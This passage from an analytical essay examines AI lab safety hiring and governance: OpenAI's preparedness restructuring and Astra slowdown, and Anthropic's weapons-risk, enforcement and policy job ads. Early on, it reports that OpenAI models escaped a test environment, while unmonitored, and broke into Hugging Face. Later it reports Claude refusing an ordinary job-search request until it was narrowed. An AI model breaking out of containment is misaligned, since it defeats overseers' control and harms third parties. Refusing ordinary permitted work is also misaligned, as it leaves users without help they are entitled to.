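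Still, one week is too short to give the new structure much credit for the slowdown. Staff had probably begun evaluating Astra under the old one. The slowdown was also a response to an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both this incident and the early Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The measures included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run.

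The same incident weakens the case for the old structure, since having one person in charge had not been enough to prevent it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left the model that escaped unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. Forecasting what models can do was a central part of the preparedness team's job, and the team had a dedicated head when the breach came to light. It isn't clear whether the team had missed the danger or had warned about it and failed to persuade anyone.

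It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development at the Critical threshold. It continued smaller-scale training in August under tighter controls, and restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI can answer that the halt applies only once a model reaches the threshold, and that the new requirements were in place by then. But OpenAI itself had judged the model, the safeguards and the timing. Glaese, who was responsible for both research and safety, presented the finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

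### Who is rewriting the framework

OpenAI announced in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and covered training as well as release. One reason is that a model with strong cyber skills can do damage during training or testing, as the Hugging Face breach had shown. Revising the framework had been one of the Head of Preparedness's advertised duties. Scandinaro had given up that post before the announcement, and OpenAI hasn't said who took over the task.

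OpenAI then lost another obvious candidate for the post when David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in early October. According to *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026), he was also the main drafter of the framework's second version, and OpenAI had not announced a successor at the time.

Robinson's criticism carries more weight than Leike's because he was still at OpenAI during the reorganisation and the Astra decision. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He objected in particular to the company's habit of releasing products, finding problems and then improving its safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic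 failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

The August slowdown fits Robinson's description fairly well, since much of the tightening came after a breach. But he attributed the problem to culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, neither a new framework nor another Head of Preparedness would be enough on its own to fix it.

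## Advertisements for weapons specialists and policy staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs

Anthropic, which Scandinaro had left for OpenAI, drew similar attention in March 2026 when it advertised a much less senior job, "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives". Many people first saw the advertisement on X, according to Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic is looking for a weapons and explosives expert. Here’s why* (2026). Some assumed it was a joke, and others thought of Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the *Terminator* films that accidentally invents a hostile AI.

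### The chemical weapons advertisement

Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) advertised a job stopping the company's models from helping people make such weapons. The duties included writing threat models that cover ingredients, synthesis routes and ways of turning a chemical into a weapon. The manager would also design capability evaluations, review traffic for violations of the rules, help engineers build automatic detectors, and respond quickly to dangerous requests. The pay was $245,000 to $285,000.

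Anthropic asked for a PhD in chemistry or a related field and at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. It also wanted knowledge of dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The advertisement also gives the minimum education as a bachelor's degree or equivalent, a line that appears in Anthropic's advertisements for quite different jobs. The PhD may therefore have been less strictly required than press reports suggested.

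The title was easy to misunderstand because it names the weapons but not the work of preventing them. It also uses "policy" in the safeguards sense, which few people outside the labs would know. An Anthropic spokesperson later told Axios that the company names the exact harm in its job titles to attract the right candidates. That makes sense for a chemical defence specialist searching a job board, but X users saw the title without the duties.

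The news in March 2026 probably added to the concern about Anthropic's advertisement for a weapons expert. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Sim, in *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns*, connected worries about AI and weapons with the US-Israeli war with Iran. But the events of March don't explain why the company wanted a weapons expert, because it was already advertising the job in January. One job board dates its copy of the advertisement to 13 January, and Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, wrote about it on 21 January after a reader sent it in. The LinkedIn version was about a week old when Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) covered it on 18 March, so Anthropic had probably advertised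 the job there again.

### Hare's objection

Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme *AI Decoded*, objected to the job even though she understood its purpose. She asked whether it is "ever safe" for AI systems to handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons. She said no treaty or other regulation covers this work, which is "happening out of sight". GMX reported that some experts feared this work gives AI tools information about weapons, even if developers instruct the tools not to use it.

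An evaluator can test a model without training it on anything new, by asking questions and having an expert grade the answers. A model trained on large amounts of public text probably contains much of the chemistry already. Building safeguards carries more risk. Engineers often train detectors on examples of dangerous requests and answers, which someone has to collect or write, and a threat model that includes synthesis routes would be dangerous if it leaked. But a lab that avoided the subject entirely would have no good way to find out whether its model could already help someone build a bomb.

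Safeguards also have to avoid blocking harmless requests. When Konrad asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help find similar jobs at other companies, it refused until he narrowed the search. Someone who knows about chemical weapons should be better than a general content moderator at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Hare's point about regulation is harder to answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and Anthropic listed knowledge of it as an advantage, but the convention doesn't cover how a company should test a chatbot. Some national law does apply. OpenAI restricted its job for a researcher on biological and chemical risks to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, because the work might involve export-controlled technical data. Export controls limit who can see such data but don't require anyone outside the company to check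 the work.

Anthropic told the BBC, correctly, that the role was similar to others it had already created. Its *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* (2025), for work on radiological and nuclear risks, dates from July 2025. This doesn't answer Hare, though, because any earlier work was also done out of sight.

### OpenAI's higher offer

Press reports compared the job with OpenAI's advertisement for the biological and chemical risk researcher, who could earn up to $455,000. GMX called this almost twice what Anthropic was offering, but that is true only of Anthropic's minimum. OpenAI's maximum was about 60% higher than Anthropic's maximum.

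The jobs also require different skills. OpenAI wanted research engineers who could build test questions and graders, keep old evaluations up to date, and write reports that leadership could trust during a launch. It didn't ask for a degree in chemistry or biology. Engineers with these skills could work on almost any part of a model, so labs probably have to offer them more than they offer experts in nerve agents. The other pay ranges reported for the same job, $295,000 to $445,000 and $310,000 to $460,000, match those of OpenAI's other preparedness researchers, so knowledge of dangerous biology or chemistry doesn't seem to have raised the pay.

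The pay gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller when the jobs compared are more alike. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, an expert in biological and chemical risks who would lead attacks on the company's own safeguards to find their weaknesses, is much closer to the Anthropic job. At a more senior level, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Manager, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives and Advanced Weapons* pays $375,000 to $455,000 for building a team of investigators and leading the most serious cases. The top of that range equals the figure that made OpenAI's pay look so much higher.

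OpenAI had also been looking for a more senior specialist. Its advertisement *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025) is dated 23 September, when the company had no head of preparedness. Having a separate lead for one category of risk fits OpenAI's decision that spring to divide preparedness work among several teams.

### Thirty-two openings in July

Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 "very scary" openings at Anthropic in July 2026. The jobs covered chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams, cybercrime and other harms, and most paid in the mid to upper $200,000s. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* treated the job titles as a statement of what the company fears.

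The dates suggest a simpler reason for the number, which is that Anthropic had approved a batch of hires. It published *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) on the evening of 10 July. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) followed three minutes later, and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) about half an hour after that. Their internal job numbers are 266165, 266166 and 266168. Copies of *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) are dated 12 July, and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) appeared on 13 July. Axios didn't publish its full list, so some of these six may not be among the 32, but a count in June could well have been much lower even if the danger was just as great.

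The analysts enforce Anthropic's usage policy, the rules on what people may do with its models. The amount of enforcement work depends heavily on how many people use the models. If one conversation in a million needs a specialist's attention, ten times as many conversations will need about ten times as many specialists, even if the model stays the same. Epoch AI found that go-to-market jobs had become Anthropic's largest category of openings, which also suggests more enforcement work, since more customers mean more conversations to police.

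More capable models also make each missed case worse, so the company may want more reviewers per conversation. We can't separate this from ordinary growth using the count. Nobody has published an earlier count made by the same rules, and without a total for Anthropic's openings in July, we can't tell whether the 32 were a growing share. My best guess is that growing enforcement work explains most of the number, with more capable models as part of the reason.

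The duties of particular jobs are better evidence of danger. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), published on 20 August, advertises a job governing access to the company's "most sensitive cyber-relevant model capabilities". Anthropic would have little need for this role unless it thought its models had abilities too risky to give to everyone. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), published a day later, covers weapons that people have always been able to misuse, so it looks more like a sign of a growing department dividing up its policy work than of a new danger.

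Anthropic's job titles also do not show which risks worry the company most. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January that biological attacks worried him most, but the July advertisements listed child safety and account identity alongside nuclear weapons.

Axios also argued that Anthropic was putting money behind its beliefs. At the midpoint of the chemical weapons manager's pay range, 32 salaries come to about $8.5 million a year before equity, which is about what six employees would receive in stock at OpenAI's 2025 average. The hiring is a real expense, but a frontier lab could afford it even if it were not especially frightened.

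### Anthropic's policy expansion

In March 2026 Anthropic also said it would triple its policy team and open a permanent office in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*. The company was reportedly taking legal action against the Defense Department at the time. The department had called Anthropic's AI systems a supply chain risk and blacklisted the company after they failed to agree on certain surveillance uses. Sarah Heck, who had worked at the White House National Security Council and the payments company Stripe, became head of public policy. Neither Axios nor Anthropic gave the team's existing size, so it is unclear how many people the company planned to hire.

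Some of the hiring had begun before the announcement. Anthropic's *Manager, National Security Policy* (2026) is dated 20 February, and its *National Security Policy Lead* (2026) is dated 2 March. The manager would handle hiring, performance reviews and other daily work for a team that already had a head, so Anthropic was adding a layer of management. The dispute with the Pentagon had started early in the year and may still have added urgency.

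The lead would need ten years' experience and a recent top-secret clearance. The duties include proposing policy, working with government on testing and deploying models, and supporting the "adoption of AI for defense and intelligence purposes" by the United States and its allies. Anthropic evidently still wanted its models used for national security, though it refused particular uses.

Anthropic's *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* role is for an adviser who would maintain position papers and talking points, settle internal disagreements about the company's position, and test which messages work on outside audiences. The adviser would also prepare plans for responding to events within days. Experience of developing and testing messages is a minimum qualification, while deep expertise in AI policy is only a plus. A company hires someone like this when it expects to campaign on many issues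 at once, and the advertisement mentions separate teams for federal, state and international affairs.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the policy team works on model safety and transparency, export controls, infrastructure, democratic leadership in AI, and protecting households from higher electricity bills. None of the three policy advertisements lists export controls or electricity among the job's duties. They emphasise national security and general advocacy. All three jobs are in Washington or San Francisco, although Anthropic also said it was expanding its policy work around the world. Three advertisements are too few to show that Anthropic neglected the other subjects.

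Economic questions belong more to the Anthropic Institute, a research group that the company launched at the same time under co-founder Jack Clark, who had previously led policy. An advertisement for an analyst there covers jobs and the economy, the values that AI systems express, the automation of AI research, and the effect of AI on attack and defence. One sample project is to prepare options for governments in case rich economies start growing by more than 10% a year. Another is to test ways for AI systems to regulate AI companies. Anthropic would probably not hire for such work unless it took very rapid progress seriously, although describing such a future also suits a company that sells AI.

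The August cyber job involves both safeguards policy and public policy. The person hired would be Anthropic's "primary policy interface" with government and regulators, and would write reports for them. But the job is in the Safeguards department, so a count of public policy jobs by department would leave it out.

### OpenAI's policy advertisements

OpenAI's public policy jobs lean towards national security too. The company advertised for a *National Security Associate, Global Affairs* (2025) in September and for a *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026), a more general job, the following May. The table compares these advertisements with Anthropic's and with those for three other OpenAI jobs.

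| Lab | Job | Date | Advertised base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Manager, National Security Policy | 20 February 2026 | $295,000–$345,000 |
| Anthropic | National Security Policy Lead | 2 March 2026 | $295,000–$345,000 |
| Anthropic | Public Policy, Strategic Advisory | Undated | $265,000–$295,000 |
| Anthropic | Analyst, The Anthropic Institute | Undated | $295,000–$345,000 |
| OpenAI | National Security Associate | 12 September 2025 | $190,000–$280,000 |
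| OpenAI | Public Policy Manager | 27 May 2026 | $171,000–$280,000 |
| OpenAI | Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy | 2 June 2026 | $136,800–$325,000 |
| OpenAI | National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead | Undated | $252,000–$342,000 |
| OpenAI | National Security Lead, State and Local Government | Undated | $201,600–$325,000 |

The highest salaries the two labs advertise for these jobs are only $3,000 apart. OpenAI's pay ranges start lower and are much wider, probably because several of its jobs are open in more than one city or to people at different career stages. Even the best-paid of these jobs at OpenAI has a lower maximum salary than most of its preparedness research jobs.

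OpenAI's advertisement for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* states why the job exists, which most advertisements don't. The company was responding to government orders for more national security testing of advanced AI, including classified benchmarks. The lead would manage relations with the agencies involved, while technical staff in Safety Systems and Security would often design and run the evaluations. Although the job is in Global Affairs, it is closer to preparedness than to lobbying, and the findings would feed into preparedness decisions.

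OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026) has an unusual core requirement, "established trust and credibility" among people who work on AI safety, research and governance. The adviser would deal with national AI institutes, outside evaluators and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI may have wanted someone who could bring critics' concerns into the company, someone whose reputation would make its own positions more persuasive, or both.

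Some of the policy work is close to selling, because a state agency that comes to trust OpenAI on security is more likely to become a customer. OpenAI's *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs* would talk to governors' offices, police and election security officials about threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and would also look for beneficial uses of AI in their work.

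The wording about regulation also varies. In OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*, the team seeks to "further regulation", while in its *Agent Standards Specialist, Global Affairs*, the team seeks to shape policy so that it supports the company's mission. Neither advertisement is dated, and the difference is more likely to come from two versions of a standard paragraph than from a change of attitude.

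### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind was hiring for similar risks before Anthropic and OpenAI placed the advertisements for weapons specialists described above. Konrad mentions that, more than a year before January 2026, the company had advertised for a research scientist to work on biosecurity and its high-impact risks.

As with sales, Google's existing staff may do much of DeepMind's policy and enforcement work, so the number of such jobs that DeepMind advertises would be a poor guide to how much of this work it does. Similarly, Meta was dealing with governments over social media long before it trained frontier models, and its policy staff may handle AI alongside privacy and child safety, under titles that don't mention AI. Elon Musk's other companies have also long dealt with the US government, and could do some of that work for xAI.

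The publicity about weapons experts offers little evidence of whether xAI, Google and Meta are hiring them. Axios and The Next Web compared Anthropic's hiring only with OpenAI's. Konrad searched LinkedIn for jobs on chemical weapons and explosives at other AI startups and found none, although OpenAI had a similar job open at the time under the title "Chemical & Biological Risk". The search could just as easily have missed a job at xAI, and it didn't target companies the size of Google or Meta.

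Anthropic names the harm in its job titles, which also makes its openings unusually easy to find. In September, OpenAI was advertising for a "Cyber Operations Lead, Critical Harm Operations" and a "Child Safety Enforcement Specialist", which sound like much the same work as Anthropic's enforcement jobs. A lab that called these staff "operations analysts" could employ just as many without attracting press coverage.
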